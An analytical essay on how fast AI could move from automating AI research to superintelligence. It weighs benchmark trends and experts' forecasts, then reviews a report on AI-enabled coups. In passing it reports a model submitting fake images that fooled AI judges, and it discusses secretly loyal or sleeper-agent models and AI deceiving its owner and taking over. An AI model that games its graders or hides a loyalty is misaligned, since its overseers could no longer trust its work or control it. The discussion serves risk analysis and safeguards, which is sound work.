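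Ord also tries to measure how much of the work is in the question. If it takes 200 bits of information to write down a theorem, the question "is this true?" already contains 199 of them, and the answer adds one. This neatly shows that questions carry information, but it is a bad measure of effort, because the answer to the Riemann hypothesis was also one bit and took more than 150 years to find.

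The October results do not weaken Ord's main point, since people chose the 4,000 problems. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, said the company's model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". However, Ord says the abilities to pose problems and build theories could arrive very swiftly, and Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) warns against assuming that AI inherently lacks them. Nobody has a good test of these abilities, so companies also have no easy way to train for them.

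Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours without being able to ask deep questions. If AI research also consists mostly of well-defined problems, the inability to ask such questions may not matter much.

The disagreement therefore depends on what kind of ideas AI research still needs. Ord notes that someone could have explained higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of it for two thousand years. Douglas makes a similar point about the transformer, though the delay there was two years. The transformer combined parts that researchers already had, which AI is good at, whereas higher-dimensional geometry required a new kind of object. Deep learning has so far advanced mostly by combining existing ideas, which supports Patel's view, but that could change if the present methods stop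 producing progress.

Even in well-defined research, people must choose which experiments to run. The comparison with mathematics is weaker here because experiments cost far more than checking a proof. Suppose an AI succeeded as often with training methods as OpenAI's model did with mathematics, about once in every 11 tests, and each test used $1 million of computing power. Each success would then cost about $11 million. An AI that thought of ten times as many ideas of the same quality would only have a longer queue of tests. It would need better judgement about which ideas to test, and METR found in November that the best models still lacked this kind of judgement when designing AI evaluations.

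A proof also stays true regardless of later work, while two training methods that each save a third of the computation may save less than expected when a company combines them. However, some AI research tasks, such as making training code run faster, are nearly as easy to check as a proof. So Patel's comparison works well for part of AI research but badly for the part that needs large training runs.

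Patel's date leaves some room for delay, though. AI took 16 months to get from Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis, and his essay came about 37 months before the start of 2030. AI research could take twice as long as mathematics did and still leave a few months to spare. The next step, from excellent AI research to expert ability in every field, is more doubtful.

### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index benchmark gives some idea of how well AI does work that is hard to check. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the benchmark as 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them and earned over $140,000. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to do the whole job. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the main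 score is the share of projects in which human judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. The record rose to 4.2%, then to 16.1% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and to 41.3% with Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic reports scores of about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that November, but the best public model fell short of an ordinary freelancer on nearly three in five projects.

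The rise came partly from better models and partly from changes in how they were tested. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, says that the testers had added a second agent that behaved like a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for correction. Claude Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for other models. Customers can use the same setup, so the improvement is real, but the gain from first adding a critic can't be repeated.

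The testers also tried replacing the human judges with AI, but the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's work by a factor of nearly three and Claude Opus 4.8's by about two and a half. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model. A company that trained an agent with such a judge would partly be training it to fool the judge. A proof checker avoids that problem in mathematics, which is probably a large part of why AI passed human experts there first.

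Jobs inside an organisation seem harder still. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on Epoch AI's own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. But when Epoch AI tested six models in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Freelance projects come with a brief and all the files, whereas an employee has to find out what the job requires. Work that meets two thirds of the requirements may also be of little use if someone else has to find and fix the rest.

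The gap means that AI could become superhuman at mathematics before it becomes superintelligent, because superintelligence has to cover virtually all cognitive tasks, including those where AI improves most slowly. The gap also somewhat supports Tadepalli's objection that an excellent AI researcher could still lack the data to become good at other work.

But the gap is closing very quickly. The odds of success are a better measure than the percentage, which has to flatten out as it nears 100. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds rose from 1:39 to about 0.7:1 in 13 months, doubling about every 2.7 months. If that continued, the best agent would match professionals on 90% of the projects by about September 2027. The extrapolation is crude, since it includes the one-off gain from the critic, and the last projects may need abilities that the earlier ones did not. Even at half that speed, the best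 agent would reach 90% by the middle of 2028. Slow progress on work that is hard to check is therefore a much weaker reason to expect a long delay between superhuman mathematics and a general system than it was in October 2025.

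## Forecasts of a slower path

Most people who doubt that superintelligence will arrive within a few years accept that AI is improving very quickly. They doubt that AI research done by AI would keep speeding up, or that skill at such research would carry over to other work. Others claim that powerful AI will take decades to change the economy, which could be true even if superintelligence arrived next year.

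### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

The futurist Ramez Naam, who foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries, expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that AI's effect on its own development would have to be five to ten times stronger for the feedback loop to sustain itself.

AI already beats people at some narrow tasks, but Naam thinks its progress on real research is far behind what *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's time horizons predict. Higher benchmark scores bring smaller and smaller gains in research. Ideas also get harder to find, so even keeping the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and companies may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. Naam saw no sign of acceleration by September. He also took OpenAI's data as evidence that the loop was weak, because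 AI could still automate only short pieces of the research process (summarised in Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*).

Naam's estimate seems to use the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research productivity by about 15%. A loop five to ten times too weak would raise it by only 1.4% to 2.8% per point. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, researchers would have become 1.25 to 1.6 times as productive. The next table compares this with the estimates made at Anthropic and METR.

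| Estimate | Uplift | Points gained | Gain per point | How many times too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naam | 1.25 to 1.6 | 16 | 1.4% to 2.8% | 5 to 10 |
| Kwa, spring 2026 | 2.5 | 16 | 6% | 2.4 |
| Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 4 | 16 | 9% | 1.6 |
| Cotra, October 2026 | 10 | 23 to 31 | 8% to 11% | 1.4 to 1.9 |

The last row assumes that Anthropic's best internal model gained another 7 to 15 points in the six months after the spring, the range between its old pace and its new one. None of the estimates reaches the 15% threshold, so Naam could be right that the loop can't yet sustain itself. But the shortfall looks closer to a factor of two than to a factor of five or ten. If software efficiency is growing tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7%, and only the estimates by Naam and Kwa are still below it.

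METR's assessment of Anthropic contradicts Naam's claim, made less than six weeks earlier, that nothing had accelerated. According to Smith, even the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is near, agree that AI progress has sped up. The comparison with *AI 2027* is also out of date, since the AI Futures Project now puts AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the scenario. However, both replies depend heavily on one company, Anthropic, and a single doubling could still come from a change that it can't repeat.

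Both sides can use OpenAI's November figures. As Theo Jaffee, whom Smith cites, points out, AI still can't fully automate even the smaller research tasks. But its success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. If the odds of success keep rising at that rate, AI will complete 90% of such tasks by early 2028. Naam's description of the present could therefore be accurate but a poor guide to 2028, although longer tasks would take longer to automate.

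Garicano and Imas note that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and they infer from their model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The growth equation already allows for this, and progress can still accelerate as long as the returns to research effort are above 1. Their argument for a slower path is stronger if most of the extra money goes on chips for experiments, because more AI researchers wouldn't make those chips cheaper.

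In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that huge numbers of AI agents working in parallel would speed up progress as much as many people expect. If the speed of progress rises with the 0.6 power of the number of researchers, a thousand times as many researchers would make it about 63 times as fast, but if the exponent is 0.3, only about eight times as fast. Nobody has measured the exponent for AI agents doing AI research, and it could be quite different from the one for human teams.

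Other critics distrust the people who produce the evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR's heavily redacted report came out shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, thinks the competitive culture of the San Francisco AI scene amplifies every concern about AI. Many people working there were already anxious a year earlier, and he recalls that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when expected.

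These are good reasons to discount polls of employees, who feel the excitement most, but weaker reasons to discount test scores, which don't depend on anyone's mood. In March, before most of this evidence appeared, Lambert (2026) argued in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI really was improving itself but that friction and complexity would prevent a fast takeoff. He still expected at least a year of rapid progress, so the rapid progress since then does not refute his argument.

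### Erdil's median of 2040

On 27 November, Daniel Kokotajlo debated the question with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, had expected them to disagree more. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

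Erdil said that the main difference was how much each of them believed in a "software-only singularity", his name for a very large software intelligence explosion. Software improvements would have to keep leading to further improvements through many factors of ten before the effect faded, giving perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil put the chance of this in the next three years at 10% to 20%, because he thinks the evidence is too limited for high confidence.

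This is a stricter standard than returns to research effort above 1. In the middle case of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the returns start above 1 but soon fall below it, so someone could accept their estimate and still think the loop would slow down too early. Even assuming that AI had already taken over all the research, they put the chance of ten years of progress in one year at only about 20%. Erdil did not assume that, so he is, if anything, slightly more confident of a large explosion than they were in 2025.

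Kokotajlo answered that he thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, though it could happen in 2028 or 2029. Progress would then, more likely than not, accelerate a lot. Current weaknesses, such as AI's need for large amounts of data to learn anything, would "melt away relatively quickly", leaving AI that learns flexibly from any kind of experience.

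Each step is reasonable, but the uncertainty compounds. Suppose there is a 75% chance that companies automate AI research before 2029. If automation then has a 70% chance of causing an explosion, the overall chance is 53%, close to Kokotajlo's estimate. If it has a 27% chance, the overall chance is 20%, which is Erdil's estimate. The two could agree on how soon AI will do all the research and still differ this much, because they disagree largely about what happens afterwards. METR's November results are better evidence about whether research will be automated than about whether an explosion would follow.

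Erdil's forecast has also changed a lot. In 2025 Patel interviewed Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu as they were leaving the research group Epoch AI to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. The opening part of that interview was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", which would have meant about 2055. If full automation in 2040 is roughly the same milestone, his forecast moved about 15 years earlier in about a year and a half. The new date may still be right, but the shift suggests that he might change it again.

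If an explosion and full automation are treated as the same event, Erdil's figures imply a chance of about 10% a year until the end of 2028 and about 4% a year from then until 2040. This drop makes sense if the software loop either accelerates soon or turns out to be weak, after which progress would depend on chips, money and data. On these figures, the next two years carry more risk than any later two-year period, even though the forecast's median is 14 years away.

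Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. By December 2027 it should be clear whether Kokotajlo's forecast was too early, but Erdil's date will be much harder to check.

### Learning other kinds of work

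Even if AI took over AI research, it might have trouble learning anything else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that becoming good at solving problems requires a source of them, and that the only source is slow, difficult contact with the real world. An AI confined to a data centre would become excellent at the tests inside it. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target.) To become superintelligent at everything, AI would need years of expensive use in businesses, hospitals and other workplaces.

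This is a better argument against a short takeoff than the general observation that progress gets harder, because it concerns something that faster AI research would not supply. It also fits the evidence from freelance and office work, where AI performs worse than it does in mathematics. But the argument is weaker if AI becomes able to learn as efficiently as people do. A new employee doesn't need a million examples of the job, so it must be possible to learn from far less experience than current AI requires.

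AI could also collect experience on a scale that no person can. A million copies working for a week would gain more than 19,000 years of work experience if what they learned were combined. Some lessons would still take longer, such as whether a five-year business plan succeeds. Reed's objection therefore applies best to work with slow results, and much less to accounting or software support.

Paul Christiano disputes that AI would need this broad experience to become dangerous. He told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Such a system would fall short of superintelligence if it were bad at enough ordinary work, such as architecture. But a government would still have reason to fear it if it were far better than the government's own experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

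Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but accepts part of the sceptics' case. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress that Patel describes. Patel replies that he has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He thinks it is "totally wrong" to conclude that GPT-6 can automate all office work. He forecasts that AI will first become an excellent AI researcher and then help to remove the weaknesses that the reader sees. Poor results in offices today are therefore weak evidence against his forecast, but they would be much stronger evidence if they continued after AI had taken over AI research.

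### Slow progress and slow adoption

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the belief that AI will soon automate AI research from the beliefs that superintelligence will follow quickly and that it will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Many arguments for a slower path concern only the last of these, so even if correct, they don't bear on how long takeoff will last.

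The best-known account of a slow transformation is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world. A new AI method first has to become a useful product, then people have to adopt it and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it.

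Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a bad AI product is a tool meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer reported good results, but in real hospitals the tool missed about two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and a doctor who had done so presumably already suspected an infection. Hospitals have good reasons to test such products slowly, and a more intelligent model would not remove all of them.

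Use of AI was also shallower than headlines suggested. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but work use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Two years later, Noah Smith writes on his blog Noahpinion that AI is now better than people at most mental tasks, so "AGI" has in some sense arrived, yet the world looks much the same apart from a boom in data centres. He also thinks AI in 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is an intelligence explosion before then.

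None of this does much to slow the feedback loop inside an AI company, because its researchers can use a new model without first persuading a hospital or rebuilding a factory. AI took over about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development within months, whereas electricity took decades to spread through factories.

Slow adoption could still lengthen takeoff indirectly. If Reed is right, AI needs to be widely used in order to learn. AI companies also need revenue from customers to buy chips, so disappointing sales could force them to buy fewer. However, the leading companies' revenue has grown very quickly, and a software intelligence explosion would by definition happen without extra chips.

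Narayanan and Kapoor expected few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where human ability is so limited that computers far outperform everyone. For example, they predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. They also doubted that more research would bring proportionally more progress, because AI researchers tend to crowd around the same popular ideas.

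AI's mathematical results of 2026 count against the claim about tasks, since they showed that performance well above the best humans is possible in a subject once seen as a high point of human reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematics is unusually like chess, because a computer can check the answer without waiting for real-world results. Their claim now depends mostly on work that is hard to check, where AI is still weaker but improving fast. The point about crowding is harder to dismiss, because a million copies of one model could well have less varied ideas than a million people, which would lower the returns to research labour.

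The two sides have since narrowed their disagreement. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that if strong AGI arrived in the near future, it would not be normal at all. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a fast takeoff unlikely, but they don't advise governments to ignore the possibility. Their forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so it needs to be supported by evidence about AI's abilities.

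### What groups of forecasters expect

Surveys of AI researchers have produced later dates than most individual forecasts. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the median was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. They asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation, and the median was 2116.

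In the 2022 survey, researchers also estimated how soon machine intelligence would be vastly better than humans at all professions, supposing machines had already become better than people at every task. The median researcher gave a 10% chance of this within two years of that point and 60% within 30 years. AI researchers at that time therefore expected takeoff to start late and take a long time.

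METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about faster AI research in a small pilot study published in August 2025. Later that year, the institute reported the views of a much larger panel of AI experts from universities, industry and policy organisations.

| Group and date | What it forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 738 AI researchers, 2022 | AI vastly better than humans at all professions, after machines first beat people at every task | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
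| 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | median 2047 |
| The same survey, different wording | All occupations fully automatable | median 2116 |
| AI experts in the pilot study, 2025 | AI progress three times as fast by 2029 | about 20% |
| Superforecasters in the pilot study, 2025 | The same | about 8% |
| Panel of 339 experts, late 2025 | A "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI cuts years of research to days or weeks | 23% on average |

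These figures can't simply be averaged, because the groups answered different questions. The pilot study was too small to show what experts in general believe, and many of the researchers in the larger surveys had no forecasting experience. All the answers also predate the evidence from 2026. After METR's findings at Anthropic, the threefold speedup in the pilot study no longer looks remote, although that question was about the whole field rather than one company.

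Erdil's forecast looks less sceptical beside these older ones. He gives a probability for AI beating every human expert before 2029. In 2025, the panel gave about the same probability to a less extreme outcome with a deadline two years later. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he "could well be next". Correcting for that bias would move the group forecasts earlier, but past errors were mostly about how soon AI would reach a given ability. Nobody can yet test a forecast of how long superintelligence takes to follow AGI.

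## The AI-enabled coups report of 2025

Someone could use AI to seize power whichever of these forecasts is right, and possibly years before superintelligence. Tom Davidson, who also built the 2023 model of takeoff, argued this with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try, and that one of them could succeed even in an established democracy.

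### The people a ruler depends on

The report starts from the fact that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to cooperate.

In AXRP's episode 46, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson describes two ways of taking power illegally that don't require AI. In a military coup, officers take over abruptly. In an executive coup, a leader who holds office removes the checks on it one by one, for instance by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Venezuela, for example, was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, though it would be hard to say exactly when it changed. Established democracies rarely have military coups, but Davidson thinks they are less well protected against executive coups.

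Whether a military coup succeeds depends largely on what soldiers expect each other to do, an argument Davidson bases on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Most soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they go along with whoever seems to be winning, and a small group can succeed by convincing the rest that it has already won. According to Forethought, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

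Governing after a coup takes far more people than seizing power. Davidson mentions another case in Ghana, in which officers seized power and eventually gave it back because so much of society was unhappy with how they ran the country. A ruler could use sufficiently capable AI to replace the people who would not cooperate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes research on AI risk, Davidson added that countries would no longer need healthy, empowered citizens to compete with each other.

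### AI that obeys one leader

Forethought uses "singular loyalty" for AI that replaces staff and obeys one person or a small group. A leader could arrange this openly. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president orders the use of AI throughout the executive branch and requires it to put presidential instructions first, with minimal checks on their legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it. In another scenario, an army buys robots during a crisis and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first when the two conflict.

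Davidson thinks obedient military AI could be enough for a coup by itself. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president who wanted to stay in office illegally would probably get little help from them. With military robots, the buyers would decide whom or what the robots obey. A president could argue that they should obey him, because the commander-in-chief has always given the orders and existing drones aren't built to check whether orders are lawful. Davidson told AXRP that such an arrangement would go against the intention of the Constitution, but he wasn't confident that the text rules it out.

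The report does not predict that AI will be this obedient by default, since many people will insist that it follow the law. But even leaders who aren't considering a coup have ordinary reasons to want obedient staff, and a threat of war could rush the decision. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do when two branches of government disagree about whether an order is legal. Many generals may think a weapon that can refuse orders is more dangerous than one that can't. This seems the most convincing part of the report, because the scenario requires no secrecy or technical trick.

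### Hidden loyalties

An AI with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its users or the public while working for someone else. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest risk, because they control how the models are made. If AI had replaced a company's researchers and obeyed the chief executive, the executive could have it make the next models secretly loyal without any other person finding out. Those models would help build their successors, and governments and armies would eventually be using their descendants.

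The main evidence that this is possible comes from experiments with "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to hide a behaviour until a certain condition occurred. But hiding one behaviour is much easier than passing a complicated loyalty through several generations of models while experts look for it.

Davidson doubts that anyone could get away with giving a model a secret loyalty today. Models behave too erratically, employees and customers test them in unpredictable ways, and the training data leaves records. Even a loyalty that passed every test might come to light five years later, if someone invented a better test and a copy of the model still existed. He thinks that for most of an intelligence explosion, a plotter might have to conclude that "you might get caught", a risk that doesn't apply to a president who demands obedient AI in public.

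### Exclusive access

If everyone had equally good AI, rival groups could keep each other in check. Forethought expects access to become more concentrated, both between companies and inside them. The cost of developing a leading model was rising about 2.5-fold a year, which only a few companies can afford. A government might also merge the leading projects into one for security. Within a company, executives might limit the most dangerous models to a handful of people. They could have good safety reasons for doing so, but outsiders would see much the same thing if the executives were planning to misuse the models.

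The people with access could get better advice than their opponents on strategy, propaganda and weak points in the law, which would give them a great advantage in a political struggle. Davidson is less sure that this would be enough for a coup without obedient AI in government. They would most obviously use the advice to get obedient AI adopted, or to learn how to hide an AI's loyalty to them. Alternatively, the group could secretly design and build its own weapons, but he says this depends on "more sci-fi-esque claims" about what superintelligent AI could do.

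"AI-Enabled Coups" combines all three dangers in a story set in 2030. The US government puts one person in charge of a national AI project. This person replaces the researchers with obedient AI, then uses it to build hidden loyalties into new AI systems. No outside body is skilled enough to find these loyalties, and the armed forces adopt the systems. The story shows how one danger can lead to another, but it requires many things to go wrong in succession.

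### How capable the AI would have to be

The central assumption of Forethought's report is that AI surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter most for seizing power: weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking. The report also assumes that this AI uses no more computation than a human brain, so a company could run millions of copies, and that it can control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers.

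This is less than superintelligence, because the AI could be mediocre at architecture or philosophy and need not be far ahead of the best experts in anything. But it is much more than an ordinary capable system, and in April 2025 "AI-Enabled Coups" said that AI was still too limited to help much with a coup. Some passages go beyond the central assumption and describe millions of superintelligent systems working for one person. The conclusions that depend on those passages, such as that a secret arms programme could outdo a national army, require stronger AI than the rest.

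The necessary abilities probably won't all arrive together either. Davidson expects AI to become good at persuasion before it becomes good at political strategy, because there are countless examples of conversations to learn from, while a political plan can take years to succeed or fail. Some parts of the argument would work with weaker AI:

| Use of AI | What the AI has to do | Would AI below top-expert level be enough? |
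|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and censorship | Sort through huge numbers of messages and records | Probably |
| Propaganda | Write persuasively for many different audiences | Largely |
| Replacing officials who might refuse | Do most of an ordinary job reliably | For routine work |
| Replacing soldiers who might refuse | Operate dependable robots in difficult conditions | Perhaps, with much better robots |
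| Hidden loyalties | Get past expert tests for years | Probably not |
| A secret arms programme | Outperform a state's own weapons researchers | No |

Surveillance requires the least capable AI. Davidson notes that a surveillance state consists largely of narrowly defined tasks, which also makes it hard for an AI company to recognise and refuse them. A government that mainly wants people to be afraid would care little about the kind of missed cases and false alarms that made the sepsis tool a failure.

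AI could also weaken officials' check on a leader long before it can do all their work, because the leader doesn't have to replace everyone. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 officials, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or telling the press. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 cooperate is only 0.6%. If AI takes over 90 of the jobs, the chance that the remaining ten all cooperate is 60%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real officials influence each other.

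None of the six leading models that Epoch AI tested in November 2026 met its standard for employees, so a government that replaced most of its officials with AI now would probably work badly. Some rulers would accept that, since they already prefer loyal officials to competent ones.

Two essays from 2026 apply the report to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic at first considered too dangerous to release to the public. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that such a model reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. This is plausible, but governing a country is much harder than disrupting it. *The coup that arrived early* goes further and says the threats in the report had started to resemble the present. That seems right only about exclusive access. A company that keeps its best model to itself has an advantage over everyone else, but that doesn't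 give it control over officials or soldiers.

### How takeoff speed affects misuse

If a decade passes between AGI and superintelligence, many leaders will have the chance to misuse AI that is good enough for a coup. They will also have time for the slow steps, such as replacing officials and buying robots. But rivals will have time to catch up and auditors to develop better tests, and voters may be able to remove a leader before those steps are complete.

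A short takeoff leaves less time for all of this and makes any lead more important. The next table multiplies three delays by the speed of progress to convert them into years of progress at today's pace. The three-month delay is roughly how long Anthropic took to release Claude 3.5 Sonnet after developing it in early 2024.

| Pace of AI progress | Lead of 6 months over rivals | Delay of 3 months before release | 1 year to pass a law |
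|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 0.5 years | 0.25 years | 1 year |
| Twice as fast | 1 year | 0.5 years | 2 years |
| Five times as fast | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 5 years |
| Ten times as fast | 5 years | 2.5 years | 10 years |

Five years of progress is a very large advantage, more than the time between GPT-2 and GPT-4. A tenfold pace is far from certain, since it depends on the returns to research effort and the supply of chips, but even a fivefold pace would fit two and a half years of progress into six months.

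However, a rival six months behind would still get each new ability six months after the leader, no matter how fast AI improves. Faster progress widens the gap between their abilities during that time. To keep that advantage, the leader would have to seize power within those months or use them to hold the rival back. Forethought mentions buying up more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotage.

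The speed of takeoff therefore changes which kind of coup is most likely. Introducing obedient AI into ministries and armies takes years, so a long takeoff suits a head of state who removes checks gradually. A short takeoff suits a small group with exclusive access, if it can act without waiting for factories or government purchasing. Hidden loyalties would also be harder to find in a short takeoff, because the AI would improve faster than the tests.

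It is hard to say which is more dangerous overall. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson guessed 10% but called the number "very made up". Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about 1% a year. A one-year takeoff would be equally dangerous only if that year's risk were about ten times as high. A large enough lead could raise the risk that much, but nobody has a good way to estimate this.

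### The main objections

One reason to be less worried is that AI capabilities spread quickly. The report's own figures partly support this, since training was getting cheaper so quickly that less wealthy groups could often copy a leading model within a year or two. In 2026, Chinese models were only about six months behind. But the report argues that even a few months could matter enormously once progress accelerates, and that companies probably won't release their most dangerous capabilities at all.

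Davidson gave a better reply on the AXRP podcast, which applies even if everyone has the same AI. If the army's robots run software that obeys the president, the opposition can't install its own software on them. It also can't give its AI the legal powers of a ministry. The spread of AI therefore counters the danger of exclusive access well, but it does much less to counter the danger of obedient AI in government.

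Institutions might also adapt. The legislature could get its own AI advisers, and armies already guard against foreign infiltration. Qureshi quotes Hadshar's answer that checks and balances developed over centuries "to work at human speeds and human capability levels", so it isn't clear that they will work at the speed of AI. This is a reason to doubt that institutions will adapt by themselves, but not a reason to think they can't. A court that takes a year over a case will be too slow, but it may be able to keep up if it uses AI to prepare its rulings.

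Hadshar also thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup or any other dramatic moment. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives a fictional example that begins in 2029, when a company's AI becomes as good at AI research as human scientists and sets off an intelligence explosion. Institutions would find such a gradual change harder to resist, because there might never be a single event that obviously required a response.

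Physical force still requires hardware, and software companies don't have armies. As far as Davidson knows, arms manufacturers have never used their own weapons to take over a rich country. He suggests this is because they would need trained soldiers and armies buy from many suppliers. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and one dominant AI company might be involved in designing nearly all of them. Forethought also cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1, though a low cost wouldn't necessarily make them useful soldiers.

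Davidson concedes that controlling the hardware might be very difficult for a company. An automated army would have hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors and military staff checking the designs. A plotter couldn't be confident that a hidden loyalty in one general model would carry over to all of them. But a coup might need only a small part of the army. If 10% of the systems obeyed the plotters and the other 90% had instructions to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% could be enough. The difficulty of controlling hardware is a fairly strong objection to the possibility of a coup by a company, but a much weaker one when the plotter is a head of state who already commands the army.

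Finally, someone who uses AI to seize power may lose it to the AI. An AI that can deceive everyone else on its owner's behalf might be deceiving its owner too. Filan suggested that this should deter company leaders, who already have comfortable lives and would be foolish to accept even a one-in-20 chance of an AI taking over the world. Davidson replied that a company might have much better tests than outsiders and might trust its AI because the AI had passed them. He also expects companies to put AI into powerful positions anyway, so a hidden loyalty might add little to the risk they were already taking. But he accepted that plotters would probably have to deploy their AI in the army faster than they otherwise would, and that leaders who took misalignment seriously would hesitate.

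A president who wrongly believes that an AI is loyal is still dangerous, because the coup can succeed first and the AI can take over afterwards. The objection is a good reason for ambitious people to be cautious, but it protects everyone else only if those people act on it.

### Safeguards and who would have to adopt them

Forethought proposes rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to make sure that several groups have enough power to resist a coup. The table gives the main proposals.

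| Safeguard | Who would have to adopt it | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups | AI companies, in their rules for model behaviour and their government contracts | All three dangers |
| Audit models, training data and code for hidden loyalties | AI companies, preferably with outside auditors | Hidden loyalties |
| Security that also restricts senior executives | AI companies | Tampering, and secret use of models without safeguards |
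| Give auditors, legislators and other officials access to strong AI | AI companies | Exclusive access |
| Build military AI with models from several independent developers | Governments and armed forces | Hidden loyalties |
| Allow no single person to command enough military AI for a coup | Governments and armed forces | AI that obeys one leader |
| Forbid the use of government AI for party advantage | Governments | Gradual removal of checks |
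| Avoid merging AI development into one national project | Governments | Exclusive access and hidden loyalties |
| Develop better audits and build agreement on the rules | Researchers and other independent groups | All three dangers |

Many of these measures would restrict the people who have to adopt them. The report admits that a determined leader could remove some of them, but it gives several reasons to try anyway. A government can't change the terms of a contract with an AI company by itself. Other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. And many leaders may be opportunists who would never plan a coup but might take power if it became easy. The last reason is persuasive, because a safeguard that only makes a coup inconvenient could stop such a person.

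*AI-Enabled Coups* also argues that powerful people should support safeguards because nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. This argument is more persuasive for most senators and company directors than for a president, who can reasonably expect to be in that position.

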